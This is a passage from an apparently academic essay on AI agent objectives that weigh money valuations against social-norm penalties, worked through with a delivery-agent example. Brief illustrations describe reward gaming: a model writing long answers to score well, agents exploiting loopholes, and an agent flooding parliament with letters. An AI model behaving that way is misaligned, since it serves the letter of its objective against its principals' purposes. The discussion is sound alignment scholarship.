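The labellers stated hypothetical amounts and did not have to pay them. Whitfill and Slocum defend this by citing a 2005 meta-analysis by the economist James Murphy and colleagues, in which the median hypothetical amount was 1.35 times what people really paid. If every labeller exaggerated by the same factor, the results here would not suffer, because multiplying all rewards by a constant doesn't change which model is best. The same exaggeration would affect the delivery agent's choices, because it compares the residents' answers with $100 of real earnings.

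The method also assumes that utility is linear in money, so an extra dollar is worth the same to a person however much they have, and a $5 improvement is worth as much as five $1 improvements. This assumption is reasonable for a few dollars, but not for sums that make up a large part of someone's income. It would also be a poor basis for comparing rich people with poor ones. Whitfill and Slocum avoid that comparison by treating the goal as the preference of a single developer. They also divide each labeller's amounts by the standard deviation of those amounts, so that labellers who give larger sums don't count for more. In a group with unequal incomes, this would remove much of the effect of wealth, but like Hibbard's ratings from 0 to 1, it would hide how much more some people care than others.

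The time a person takes to choose can also indicate how strongly they prefer one thing to another, since people tend to decide faster when the difference matters more to them. Unlike the price a person will pay, response time does not depend on what they can afford. *ResponseRank* (2025) introduces a method that can use response times. Because these times are noisy and also depend on other things, the method learns from how comparisons rank against each other rather than from the raw times.

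### Ability to pay

Suppose the delivery agent's route runs through a poorer street, where thirty residents would lose just as much sleep but can afford to pay only $2 each, or $60 in total. At a weight of 1, the loud route scores 100 − 60 = 40, so the agent takes it. The agent would avoid the loud route only if the weight were above 5/3, compared with 2/3 for the residents who would pay $5. If the agent could choose which of the two streets to disturb, it would always choose the poorer one.

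The usual repair is to give each person a distributional weight, which is larger for people with lower incomes. A common formula is

wᵢ = (ȳ/yᵢ)^η

Here yᵢ is the person's income, ȳ is the average income, and η (eta) describes how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If η is 0, everyone's dollars count equally. If η is 1, a dollar counts twice as much for someone with half the average income as for someone with the average income. The British Treasury's guidance on public spending has used 1.3.

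If the residents of the poorer street earn half the average, an η of 1 gives them a weight of 2, and the loud route scores 100 − 120 = −20. With an η of 1.3, their weight is about 2.46 and the score is about −48, almost the same as the score for the residents who would pay $5 and have a weight of 1. To be consistent, the agent should also weight the owner's $100 by the owner's income.

Many economists reject distributional weights. Ng (2016), in *Posner's Wealth Maximization for Welfare Maximization*, argues for "treating a dollar as a dollar" in specific decisions and leaving redistribution to general policy, such as taxes and benefits. The loud route earns the owner $100 and costs the residents $60. If the residents received $80 of the owner's $100, both would be $20 better off than with the quiet route. An agent that uses distributional weights takes the quiet route and gives up this gain.

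Ng concludes that all income groups can be better off if specific decisions ignore distribution and general policy takes care of it, even though taxes discourage people from earning more. Distributional weights also discourage earning if people get less favourable treatment as their incomes rise, and the weights lead to inefficient decisions.

The argument against distributional weights depends on redistribution actually happening. The designer of a delivery agent does not set taxes, and if nobody compensates the poorer street, its residents lose sleep. The case for weights is then stronger, even though they waste some money.

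### Posner and Dworkin on wealth

Ng was defending a version of an idea from the American legal scholar Richard Posner. In the 1970s, Posner proposed that judges should decide cases to maximise society's wealth. By wealth he meant the monetary value of everything, measured by what people would pay for what they lack and what they would demand for what they own. He called this "an ethically attractive guide to social policy". An agent that gives everyone a weight of 1 and measures everything in dollars follows the same principle.

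In *Is Wealth a Value?* (1980), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin replied that wealth has no value in itself. In his example, Derek is poor and sick, and he would sell a book he loves for $2 because he needs medicine. Amartya is rich and would pay $3 for it, although he will probably never read it. If someone takes the book from Derek and gives it to Amartya without payment, society's wealth rises by $1. Dworkin denied that this increase is a gain at all, which is a stronger objection than saying that the unfairness outweighs it.

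Posner defended his principle partly by arguing that people had consented to it. Someone who buys a lottery ticket accepts the risk of losing, and Posner thought people had similarly accepted rules that make society richer. Ng accepts the point about the lottery but rejects the comparison, because many people who lose under such rules never agreed to them and get no compensation. By the mid-1980s, Posner had come to treat wealth as "an incomplete guide" alongside other considerations. Ng objects that this leaves no way to decide how much each consideration should count.

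In his own version, wealth is a means to welfare. He accepts that wealth isn't valuable in itself, but argues that judges can still pursue it if general policy promotes equality. For an agent, this makes the dollar total a proxy for welfare.

The total also depends on who owns what. In Ng's example, a society has 100 units each of two goods, X and Y. If everything belongs to someone who considers a unit of X worth two units of Y, the society's wealth is 150 units of X. If it belongs to someone who considers a unit of Y worth two units of X, the same goods are worth 300 units of X. Ng still considers the measure usable because most decisions are too small to change relative prices much.

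### Preferences and welfare

Even if everyone had the same income, willingness to pay would measure what people want, which is not always good for them. A compulsive gambler may pay hundreds of dollars for a night that leaves them miserable. A resident who doesn't know that broken sleep can damage their health will pay too little for quiet.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that observed choices reflect impulses, addictions and social pressure as well as people's values, and that these can't be separated by looking at the choices alone. Someone who puts their career before their relationships may be ambitious or may be giving in to other people's expectations, and the choice looks the same either way. Companies can exploit this by getting people hooked on a product and then citing their use of it as proof that they want it.

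Some economists have tried to repair the measure by leaving out choices that people make under conditions such as addiction. Others use "laundered" preferences, meaning what people would want if they were well informed and unbiased. Edelman and colleagues think these changes improve the measure but don't fully repair it. Somebody still has to decide what counts as being well informed or which conditions distort a choice, and they can't decide that from preferences alone.

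Ng would define efficiency in terms of welfare, which he equates with happiness. This solves the problem in principle, though he admits that effects on welfare may be harder to estimate. Other economists prefer to rely on people's choices, because anyone who overrides a choice has to know better than the chooser and could abuse that power. This worry is especially serious for an agent that acts on thousands of strangers at once. A reasonable compromise is to treat prices as evidence about welfare and correct them only where there is good evidence of a mistake, such as the residents' ignorance of a health risk.

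Moral objections also have little effect on prices. Korinek points out that the people with the fewest scruples about a practice are the most likely to make a business of it. Even if a thousand firms refuse to use a cruel but cheap method, one firm that adopts it can lower the market price.

### Goods that pricing may misdescribe

Some philosophers think that certain goods should not have a price, however accurate it is. Elizabeth Anderson argued in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993) that people value things in different ways. They use tools, respect other people and love their children, and to measure all of these on a single scale is to treat them all as tools. She objected to inferring the value of life from wages, because a worker who takes a dangerous job to support a family is meeting an obligation and has not agreed that their life is worth a certain sum.

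Economists reply that the value of a statistical life concerns small risks spread over many people, and is not a price at which anyone would sell their life. They add that nobody can avoid trading money against lives. A city that spends $1 million on a crossing that will save one life, but refuses to spend $20 million on another that would also save one, has acted as if a life were worth something between those amounts. An explicit figure at least lets the city save more lives with the same budget. This is a good reason to use numbers when lives are at stake on both sides, but it does not answer Anderson's objection to taking the numbers from wages.

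The political philosopher Michael Sandel argued in *What Money Can't Buy* (2012) that putting a price on something can corrupt it. One of his examples is a 1993 Swiss survey by the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee. About 51% of residents said they would accept a nuclear waste site in their community, but only about 25% did when the question included an offer of yearly payments. Many people apparently saw accepting the site as a civic duty until the offer of money made it seem like a bad deal. Someone who inferred the residents' valuations from the second answer alone would have overestimated how much they objected to the site.

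Kenneth Arrow gave the classic economic reply in a 1972 debate about paying blood donors. He argued that a market adds an option without removing any, since people can still give blood for free. The Swiss survey suggests this is not always true, because the offer changed what saying yes meant. But an agent can estimate a valuation without offering anyone money, so Sandel's objection applies mainly to agents that pay people for permission to harm them.

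Edelman and colleagues are more concerned with what gets lost when institutions reduce values to numbers. A person wants meaningful connection, which a social media platform reduces to daily active users and the market to quarterly revenue. They propose "thick models of value", which represent values in a structured form along with the reasons for them and their social meaning. Such a model should distinguish a lasting value from a passing want or an addiction. If someone says they want to live healthily, for example, an assistant might find out whether they care about enjoying physical activity before trying to improve their blood test results.

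The most developed example is moral graph elicitation, a method by Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues. A language model interviews people about a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should answer a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It asks what they would attend to when making the choice. Some people who began by citing the Bible ended up wanting the girl to be able to talk to mentors with more life experience. Participants then judge whether a person becomes wiser by moving from one such value to another. Their judgments form a graph that shows which values the group considers wisest in that situation. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% considered the process and the result fair, even if their own value did not win.

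Edelman and colleagues also want to change what markets reward. An AI intermediary could negotiate for thousands of customers at once and pay a supplier according to how much their lives improved by their own standards. A gym would earn money when its members stayed healthy, not just when they paid their fees. An economist could welcome this as a better contract, because the new price is closer to what people want. But somebody would have to measure the improvement in a way that suppliers could not manipulate, which Edelman and colleagues list as an open problem.

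They also describe thick models as still mostly theoretical, with few working examples. A designer could use one now to check which prices are misleading, but it would not replace those prices in the objective. A moral graph can show that residents value rest for the sake of their families more than convenience, but it does not produce a dollar amount to compare with the owner's $100.

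## Social norms as terms in the objective

The objective will leave things out, however carefully a designer estimates people's valuations. People face the same problem when they hire each other, because no contract covers everything that can happen, and they rely on norms to fill the gaps. The term λN, which lowers the score when an agent breaks a norm, would let an artificial agent use norms in a similar way.

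### Reward functions as incomplete contracts

A complete contract would specify what a worker receives for every action in every possible situation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain that nobody writes one because people cannot foresee every situation, drafting takes effort, and courts cannot verify some of the facts that matter. Even a specific promise, such as $200 for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday, doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop or a delivery of rotten peas. Reward functions have gaps for much the same reasons, so even careful engineers will usually write flawed ones.

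The paper's main example is a contract that pays a worker for each box she carries across a room. Later, a vase appears in her path. She walks around it, although the contract doesn't mention vases, because breaking it could cost her money, her job or her reputation, or make her feel guilty. Lawyers call such an unwritten obligation an implied term. A robot that gets a reward for each box and has no other instructions knocks the vase over.

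A fixed penalty for broken vases would not solve the problem. If the boxes contain equipment that trauma patients urgently need, nobody cares about the vase, but the patients care a great deal if it is sacred and they believe that breaking it would anger the gods. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want the robot to predict which actions the community would condemn in each situation and give those actions a negative weight.

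Most of the penalties people face have no obvious counterpart for a robot, which has no wages or friends to lose. Guilt is easier to imitate, because people impose it on themselves. *Beyond Homo Economicus* (Anderson, 2000) reviews evidence that people keep norms partly because they regard them as binding, not only to avoid sanctions. In experiments by the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter, participants playing firms offered generous wages, and participants playing workers responded with more effort than the firms could enforce. The effort cost the workers money and could not earn them a reputation. The workers still did less than the firms asked, so self-interest mattered too.

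A designer who wants conscientious behaviour should make the norm term N measure the breach itself, not the expected punishment. If the agent subtracts only the expected punishment, a $500 fine with a 10% chance of detection counts as $50, and as nothing if there is no chance of detection.

Contract theory also gives a reason to be wary of rewarding whatever is easy to measure. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores may neglect teaching creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary can work better. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that the designer of a self-driving car might have to weaken the reward for speed if the reward for courtesy to other drivers is unreliable.

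*Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stańczak, Meade and colleagues, 2025) applies the same analysis to language models. A reward for helpful answers can teach a model to write long ones that score well without helping anyone. A model that doesn't know the local norms may recommend a bar to someone who lives where alcohol is illegal. Researchers have collected large sets of norms, but Stańczak and colleagues say that few have studied whether training on them improves a model's behaviour. They argue for such research but do not test a solution.

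### Three ways to encode a norm

Suppose the residents on the delivery route expect no noisy deliveries after 10 p.m. To look at the norm alone, we give their valuations a weight of zero, so the loud route is worth $100 to the agent.

With a norm penalty, N is 1 for a noisy delivery after 10 p.m. and 0 otherwise. If λ is 60, the loud route scores 40 and the agent takes it. If λ is 250, the route scores −150 and the agent follows the norm, but would still break it for $300. A side constraint removes the loud route from the options, no matter how much it would earn.

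It is easy to confuse treating a norm as a constraint on actions with treating it as a term in the objective. Tippit (2014), in *Modeling exogenous moral norms*, describes a proposal by the philosopher Joseph Heath, who compares norms to pruning a tree: the agent first cuts off the forbidden branches and then picks the best one left. But Heath's formula scores how appropriate an action is and adds that score to the expected utility of the action's outcomes.

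| Action | Expected utility of outcomes | Appropriateness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 13.2 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 6 | 11.0 |
| 3 | 5.8 | 0 | 5.8 |

The norm reverses the order, so the agent chooses the first action. But it would choose the third action despite the norm if that action's outcomes were better by more than 7.4. The formula is a norm penalty, unlike the pruning, which is a side constraint.

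A penalty can imitate a constraint if its weight λ exceeds any possible gain, but almost every action carries some risk of breaking a norm. With λ at $1 million, a $100 night delivery with a 0.1% chance of setting off the van's alarm carries an expected penalty of $1,000, so the agent turns it down. A constraint also has to tolerate small risks, or it would rule out almost every action.

The economist Matthew Rabin compared the two encodings under such uncertainty. In his model, an activity brings a benefit v between 0 and 1 and has a probability q of causing a harm of 1. An agent with a penalty goes ahead if v is at least q. An agent with a rule refuses if q is above a fixed limit, however large the benefit. If the limit is 0.1, the benefit 0.3 and the risk 0.2, only the agent with the penalty goes ahead. If the benefit is 0.02 and the risk 0.05, only the agent with the rule does, because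 it ignores any risk below its limit. These ignored risks add up over repeated activities. If the limit is 5%, an agent can make twenty trips that each have a 4% chance of breaking a norm, with about a 56% chance that at least one does.

Constraints can also leave an agent with no permitted action. The economist Timur Kuran used the term "moral overload" for being unable to satisfy all of one's values at once. In his model, falling short of them reduces utility through guilt, so the person can still choose the option that falls short by the least. An agent with strict constraints needs a separate instruction for these cases, such as to stop and call its owner.

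The third encoding is a probability distribution over possible rules, for an agent that doesn't know exactly what the norm is. For example, the agent might assign a 30% chance to the residents' limit being 10 p.m. and a 70% chance to it being midnight. With λ at 250, a noisy delivery at 11 p.m. scores 100 − 0.3 × 250 = 25, so the agent would go ahead. If it can ask a resident first, it earns $100 in the 70% of cases where the answer is midnight and takes the quiet route otherwise, for an expected score of 70. Asking is therefore worth up to $45. The agent still needs a penalty or a constraint to act on the distribution, but the distribution gives it a reason to ask, which a fixed rule does not.

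### Deriving a norm from people's dissatisfaction

Economists who study norms often give each person i the utility function

Uᵢ(x) = uᵢ(x) + φᵢη(x)

Here uᵢ(x) is what the person gets from outcome x, η(x) is how appropriate people consider x, on a scale from −1 to 1, and φᵢ is how much the person cares about acting appropriately. Researchers usually find η by asking people, so a critic can object that researchers could explain any behaviour by finding a suitable norm. *A Theory of Injunctive Norms* (Kimbrough and Vostroknutov, 2021) calculates η from the payoffs instead.

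They assume that people are dissatisfied with an outcome if they could have had a better one. Person i's dissatisfaction with x because c was possible is

dᵢ(x, c) = max(uᵢ(c) − uᵢ(x), 0)

Summing this over all possible outcomes c and all people gives the total dissatisfaction D(x). The outcome with the lowest total is the norm and gets an η of 1, the one with the highest gets −1, and the others fall in between in proportion.

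Suppose Ann can choose among three ways to share the use of a van with Ben.

| Option | Ann's payoff | Ben's payoff | Ann's dissatisfaction | Ben's dissatisfaction | η |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 4 + 9 = 13 | −0.2 |
| B | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 9 | 10 + 5 = 15 | 0 | −1 |

Option A has the highest total payoff, but B causes the least dissatisfaction and is the norm. Ann chooses B if 5 + φ is more than 10 − 0.2φ, or when φ is above about 4.2.

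If Ann can divide a sum of money however she likes, the same calculation makes an equal split the norm. If each dollar is worth three times as much to Ben as to her, the norm is to give him three quarters. With only two options, the norm is always the one with the higher total payoff. In the delivery example, the norm is the quiet route if each resident would pay $5 to avoid the noise, but the loud route if each can afford only $2. A norm that the agent derives from willingness to pay has the same bias towards the rich.

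The theory also determines how large a sanction should be. If Ann takes A, η falls from 1 to −0.2, a drop of 1.2 out of a possible 2, or 60%. An appropriate punishment then moves her payoff 60% of the way from the 5 she would have had under the norm to her worst payoff of 0, leaving her with 2.

Removing an option can change the norm even if nobody would have chosen it. Without C, Ben's dissatisfaction with A falls to 4 while Ann's with B stays at 5, so A becomes the norm. People behave somewhat like this. In experiments by the economist John List, participants gave less to a stranger when they could also take money from the stranger. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov attribute this to the change in the set of possible outcomes.

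This feature is a weakness for an artificial agent. An agent planning a route may consider thousands of options, many nearly identical, and the sum counts each one separately. If the agent listed C a hundred times instead of once, Ben's dissatisfaction would rise to 904 with A and 500 with B, and C would become the norm, although nothing in the world would have changed.

Kimbrough and Vostroknutov designed the theory for simple experiments among strangers and do not expect it to explain every norm. It assumes that everyone knows each other's utilities and agrees on whose dissatisfaction counts. It needs extra weights for friends, relatives or owners of property. It also cannot determine which side of the road an agent should drive on, because that depends on what other people already do.

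### Numerical weights for wrongs

Another approach is to write down the weights by hand. A forum post, *Developing a calculable conscience for AI*, proposes a formula for how bad it is to violate someone's right to life:

1,000,000 × (1 − hc)/(1 + 9,999h)

Here h is how much the person is already in harm's way, from 0 to 1, and c is their share of the responsibility for being there. Letting a typical person die has a weight of 1. Killing a bystander who is in no danger therefore counts as much as letting a million people die.

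The weight is lower for people who endanger others. It is about 3 for a highly distracted driver, 0.01 for someone who acts on a sudden bad intention and 0.001 for someone who planned the harm. An AI that can take control of a distracted driver's car would not crash it into a barrier to save one pedestrian, but it would to save four. If the AI thinks the driver is equally likely to be distracted or malicious, it averages 3 and 0.01 to get about 1.5, so it would crash the car to save two pedestrians.

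The proposal combines these numbers with ranks. Killing and torture rank above theft, so no number of thefts counts as much as one murder. The AI adds up the weights for each plan and chooses a plan with the lowest total, ideally zero.

The weights come from the author's intuitions about how many deaths would justify each killing, and the post presents them as a template that others could adjust. The formula is also very sensitive to h. Raising the AI's estimate of h from 0 to 0.001 reduces the weight of killing someone from 1 million to about 91,000, a drop of over 90%.

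Critics of conscience calculators point out that the formula leaves the hardest part to the AI, which has to recognise negligence, malice and responsibility before it can calculate anything. They argue that an AI that can do this could just as well follow a single instruction to do what people would endorse on reflection. Supporters reply that a simpler AI could check a more capable one's plans against a list of wrongs, and that most people can recognise a theft without a complete theory of human values. This reply is fair for theft but less convincing for the finer judgments of blame that the formula requires.

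### Does every norm fit in a utility function?

All these formulas assume that a norm can be part of a score. James Dreier argued in 1993, and Douglas Portmore in 2007, that we can turn nearly any moral theory into one that ranks outcomes, which philosophers call "consequentialising". We do this by including in the outcome whatever is relevant, under the theory, to whether an action is right. If breaking a promise is wrong, for example, then an outcome in which you have broken one is worse.

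The hard case is a rule against killing one innocent person even to stop two other people from each killing someone. An agent that minimises killings would kill the one. The ranking can reproduce the rule only if it depends on who is acting. If my own killings count −10 for me and other people's count −1 each, I score −10 if I kill and −2 if I don't. If the rule also forbids me to kill one person now to prevent myself from killing two later, the ranking must also depend on the time. In the objective, N would then count only the agent's own breaches in its current action. Campbell Brown argued in 2011 that some theories still don't fit, such as those that allow dilemmas in which every option is wrong.

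In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick distinguished side constraints from a "utilitarianism of rights", which tries to minimise the total number of rights violations. Such a theory would allow the police to frame an innocent man to prevent a riot. Nozick thought that constraints express the idea that people are not merely means to other people's ends. He left open whether they hold even when respecting them would lead to catastrophe. Consequentialisers can agree that framing the man is wrong, but a critic will say that their ranking gives the wrong reason, since it suggests that the police should leave him alone to keep a violation off their own record rather than for his sake.

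A machine's reasons matter more when they change its actions, and two objectives that agree on every case a designer has checked may still differ on new ones, particularly when the agent's estimates are wrong. In *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975), Joseph Raz describes an "exclusionary reason", which is a reason not to act on certain other reasons. In one of his examples, a woman is offered an investment late in the evening and has to decide before midnight. She refuses because she is too tired to judge whether it is a good investment. Similarly, a delivery agent might have a rule to ignore profit when it decides whether to enter a closed road. If a software error made the delivery look worth $1 million, this agent would still stay out, while an agent with a $250 penalty for breaking the norm would drive in.

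Amartya Sen's *Rational Fools* (1977) draws a related distinction between two motives for helping people who are suffering. The motive is sympathy if their suffering makes you feel bad, and commitment if it doesn't affect your own welfare but you think it is wrong. A weight on other people's valuations resembles sympathy, and a norm term is closer to commitment.

Sen also showed that norms can make choices look inconsistent. A polite guest who never takes the largest slice of cake will choose the medium slice when offered a large, a medium and a small one, but the small slice when the large one is gone. No fixed scores for the three slices can produce both choices. A utility function can represent them only if a slice's score depends on whether it is the largest one available. The function η in Kimbrough and Vostroknutov's theory depends on the available options in this way, whereas a score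 based only on the final state of the world does not.

In practice, a designer can write most norms as terms in a utility function, but often only if the function includes who acts, when they act and what else they could have done. Where the agent's estimates are unreliable, a separate constraint is simpler and safer.

### Respecting boundaries

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that respecting people is different from adding up what they want. He imagines a group of kind, law-abiding people whose main hobby is filling their own garages with paperclips. Their neighbours may think this is a waste, but a liberal society leaves them alone. Carlsmith uses the term "meddling preferences" for preferences about what other people do in a space that is properly theirs.

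A weighted sum includes these preferences. Suppose a man would pay $100 to keep his paperclips, and each of his thirty neighbours would pay $5 to know that they were gone. At a weight of 1, removing them scores 150 − 100 = 50. The numbers are the same as for the noisy delivery, so the sum does not distinguish the two cases, even though only the noise reaches the neighbours' bedrooms.

A designer could try to leave meddling preferences out of the valuations. Ronald Dworkin proposed something similar in the 1970s for what he called external preferences, which concern how other people live or what they receive. The agent would then need to determine where one person's space ends and another's begins. Carlsmith admits that this is often unclear, as with taxation or the territory of wild animals. He also accepts that some things, such as child abuse in a private home, justify crossing a boundary,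 though usually because somebody there is already violating another one.

In his view, a decent agent gives other people's preferences some weight of their own and helps when doing so requires little sacrifice. But he rejects an ethics that consists only of weighing preferences, partly because it would have to satisfy sadists' preferences too.

Sen proved in 1970 that boundaries can conflict even with unanimous preferences. In his example, a prude would most like nobody to read a scandalous book, but would rather read it himself than let his neighbour enjoy it. The neighbour would most like the prude to read it, and would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. If each decides for himself whether to read it, only the neighbour does, although both would prefer that only the prude did. A sum with positive weights always follows unanimous preferences, so it can never choose the result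 of their free decisions. An agent that should respect such decisions needs a constraint as well as the sum.

### Learning norms from behaviour

Because norms vary from place to place, an agent has to learn most of them. One way is to watch what people do and update its beliefs using Bayes' rule. Suppose the delivery agent starts with a 10% belief that a street has a norm against night noise. It assumes that couriers take the quiet route 95% of the time if the norm exists and half the time if it doesn't. If it sees five couriers in a row take the quiet route, its belief rises to about 73%, and after ten it reaches about 99%. If the sixth courier takes the loud route instead, the belief falls from 73% to 22%.

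How much an agent can learn about a norm from couriers' behaviour depends on what they would have done without it. If the quiet route is also the fastest and 95% of couriers would take it anyway, their behaviour is no evidence of a norm. The agent therefore has to estimate people's goals and norms together. In 2019, Tan Zhi-Xuan and Desmond Ong found that a Bayesian model that does this, treating norms as constraints shared by everyone in a situation, closely predicted how people infer norms in two scenarios. In 2024, Ninell Oldenburg and Tan applied the approach to simulated communities. Newcomers that assumed the others shared a set of rules quickly learned those rules from compliance and violations, including rules about managing resources and paying for work that benefited everyone. Agents that began with different beliefs also came to agree on the rules.

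Cavalcante Siebert, Mercuur and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Confidence in the Estimation of Values and Norms*, examined cases where behaviour fits several explanations. They used the ultimatum game, in which one player demands part of a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Their simulated players demand

weight × (what their values favour) + (1 − weight) × (what the norm favours)

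A player estimates the norm as the midpoint between the highest demand that others have accepted and the lowest they have rejected. Someone who demands 600 out of 1,000 may be ignoring the norm and following values that favour 600, or may be giving equal weight to a norm of 500 and values that favour 700. These two players behave identically until the norm changes. If it rises to 550, the first still demands 600 and the second demands 625.

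Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues tested two ways for an agent to resolve the ambiguity. It could keep playing and accept or reject demands that would reveal more, or it could ask what the player would have done under other circumstances. Both made the estimates more certain, and asking took fewer interactions. They tested this only on simulated players, whose behaviour drifted from that of real people. In the first round, the average demand was 558 in the simulation and 562 in the human data, but by the tenth, the simulated average was 647 and the human average was 584.

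### Learning norms from sanctions

Sanctions provide more direct evidence. If a resident shouts at a courier, the agent learns something that a hundred quiet deliveries might not reveal. In a 2022 experiment by Raphael Köster, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, agents learned by trial and error to collect berries. One kind was poisonous, but its effect was delayed, so the agents had trouble learning what had harmed them. In some simulated worlds, eating the poisonous berry was taboo. Agents that ate it were visibly marked, and other agents could then punish them. Agents in these worlds learned to avoid the poison better because the punishment came sooner than the illness.

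In a third version, a harmless berry was taboo as well. This "silly rule" made the agents punish each other for harmless behaviour, but it increased the group's total reward because the extra practice in recognising and punishing violations helped them learn to enforce the useful rule sooner. The agents received a built-in reward for punishing offenders, so the experiment does not explain why agents would start to enforce rules on their own.

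Silly rules may also help people judge whether a community enforces its norms. Hadfield-Menell, McKane Andrus and Gillian Hadfield argued in 2019 that a group with many such rules gives its members frequent, low-stakes opportunities to find out. If people still object when someone wears the wrong clothes to a funeral, they will probably object to a theft too. Young children seem ready to learn arbitrary rules of this kind. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite studies in which children protested when someone broke the rules of a game the children had just learned.

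An agent that learns from sanctions therefore shouldn't assume that the rules people enforce most often are the most important ones. Dress codes may produce far more disapproval than rules against poisoning because people break them more often. The agent can learn from sanctions what to include in N, but it needs other evidence to set the size of each penalty.

In 2021, Eugene Vinitsky and colleagues built an agent close to what Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield had asked for. It watches all the sanctions in its group, trains a classifier to predict which behaviour the others disapprove of, and has a built-in motive to punish accordingly. Groups of these agents developed norms that helped them cooperate in some conditions.

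More recent experiments use language models, which encode many human norms. In a 2025 study by Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli, groups of 24 to 200 model agents played a game in pairs. Each agent picked a name from a list, gaining points if its partner picked the same one and losing points otherwise. Each agent's memory held only its own recent games, yet whole groups settled on a single name. Groups often favoured particular names even when the individual agents had no bias towards them, and a small committed minority could make the rest switch. Testing agents one at a time would miss both effects.

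### Bad norms and conflicting norms

An agent that learns what a community punishes will also learn the community's prejudices. If people in a town shun any landlord who rents to a minority, the agent would subtract points for renting to members of that minority. Anderson notes that members of a group may feel bound by a social norm even if it has no moral content.

Kimbrough and Vostroknutov suggest that people criticise such norms by considering how much better off the victims could have been, as when we object to child marriage. An agent could similarly calculate which option would cause the least dissatisfaction and warn its owner if the community enforces something very different. But the result depends on whose dissatisfaction the agent counts. If it learned from the town that the minority's dissatisfaction has no weight, it would find nothing wrong with the norm.

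Disagreement about who counts is also a common source of conflict between norms. For example, whether eating meat is acceptable depends on how much weight animals get. A probability distribution over rules is unsuitable for such cases. If half the residents accept deliveries until midnight and the other half only until 10 p.m., the agent may already know this, and more observation will not reveal a single true rule. It has to follow some procedure for choosing a limit, such as holding a vote or applying the stricter one.

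### Norms that change

Norms also change over time. Stańczak and colleagues give the example of remote work, which many employers considered unprofessional before the COVID-19 pandemic. A language model with mostly older training data might still advise against it.

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models what happens if everyone has a personal assistant that learns their values. Each person's values move towards whatever suits current conditions, which keep changing, and towards the assistant's picture of the person, which is always somewhat out of date. The paper calls the second effect "alignment strength", although it measures the assistant's influence, not how well it serves the person.

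For one person and one assistant, if conditions change at a steady speed, the person's values end up behind by

speed × (α + k)/(ks)

where α is the assistant's influence, k is how fast it updates its picture of the person, and s is how fast the person learns from experience. The default settings are a speed of 0.002, a k of 0.1 and an s of 0.05.

| Assistant's influence (α) | How far the person is behind | How far the assistant is behind |
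|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.26 |

The person and the assistant are always 0.02 apart. In the model, people stop using an assistant only if it differs from them, so they would keep using this one more than 99% of the time, however far behind both had fallen. Faster updating helps a great deal; with a k of 0.5, the person is only 0.08 behind even at the highest influence in the table.

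Tomašev and colleagues also simulated 1,000 people and their assistants under sudden changes. The stronger the influence, the longer it took people to regain 90% of their earlier utility. Recovery was especially slow when α was above 0.25 and k below 0.1. After an extreme change, a population with an α of 0.1 recovered quickly, while one with an α of 0.5 remained stuck.

These results follow largely from how the model works. The assistant learns about current conditions only from its user, so all it can do is hold the user back. A real assistant might notice a change first and help its user adapt. The model also treats whatever suits current conditions as best, although Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that resisting a change in society can be a moral duty. Still, the model gives a good reason not to fix a norm term permanently. Updating it very quickly is also risky, because a few people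 could then shift the norm by staging complaints.

### Literal and enlightened compliance

Even a norm that everyone accepts leaves room for interpretation. Suppose a hospital urgently needs blood at 3 a.m. and only the loud route is open. An agent that took the rule against night noise literally would refuse the delivery. Supporters of norm-based alignment want at least "wilful compliance", in which the agent works out the implied exceptions and makes the delivery. In the longer term they want "enlightened compliance", in which the agent understands the purpose of the rules well enough to help people improve them. It might point out that the rule should mention emergencies, or ask what would happen if every courier claimed to have one.

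Sceptics reply that norms help only if the agent understands their purpose. An agent given only the rules will look for loopholes, but to understand their purpose it would in effect have to learn human values, which is the problem that norms were supposed to make easier. Human norms also depend on human limits. Anyone may write to a member of parliament, and this does no harm as long as letters take time to write. An agent that sends a million different letters overnight breaks no rule but defeats the purpose of letting people write.

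Supporters answer that an agent with a particular role needs to understand only the norms for that role, which is easier than learning everything everyone values. The agent can consider several interpretations of a norm and ask for clarification when they conflict. If it thinks a rule is wrong, it should propose a change and wait for people to approve it.

This is convincing for a delivery agent, whose exceptions are few and mostly uncontroversial, but less so for a general-purpose assistant that acts as a lawyer, a tutor and a trader on the same day, because the norms of all its roles together cover much of human life. Waiting for approval is also reasonable only when there is time, and the delivery agent can't wait if the hospital needs the blood tonight.

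## Combining prices and norms in one objective

The objective U = G + Σ wᵢvᵢ − λN contains both valuations and norms, so its designer must decide which should handle each kind of harm. Economists and philosophers have proposed using prices to settle competing claims where markets work, and norms to cover what markets miss.

### Morality where markets fail

Kenneth Arrow, who helped establish the first welfare theorem, also asked what people do when its conditions fail. If a market leaves everyone worse off than they could be, they have a reason to find another arrangement, which need not be a law. In a 1970 passage quoted in *Sustainability and Fairness Simulations Based on Decision-Making Model of Utility Function* (Kato, Kudo and colleagues, 2020), Arrow suggested that social norms are "reactions of society to compensate for market failures". Medicine was one of his examples. Most patients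 can't judge whether they need an operation, so a surgeon who cared only about profit could sell them useless ones. The norm that doctors put their patients first partly makes up for what patients don't know.

In *No Need for Morality* (1982), the philosopher David Gauthier treats morality as a constraint on self-interest that needs a justification, such as making everyone better off. In a perfectly competitive market, people who pursue their own interests already reach a Pareto-efficient outcome, so constraining them cannot make everyone better off. Gauthier still thinks people need justice to set up the market, and conscience wherever the conditions for perfect competition don't hold.

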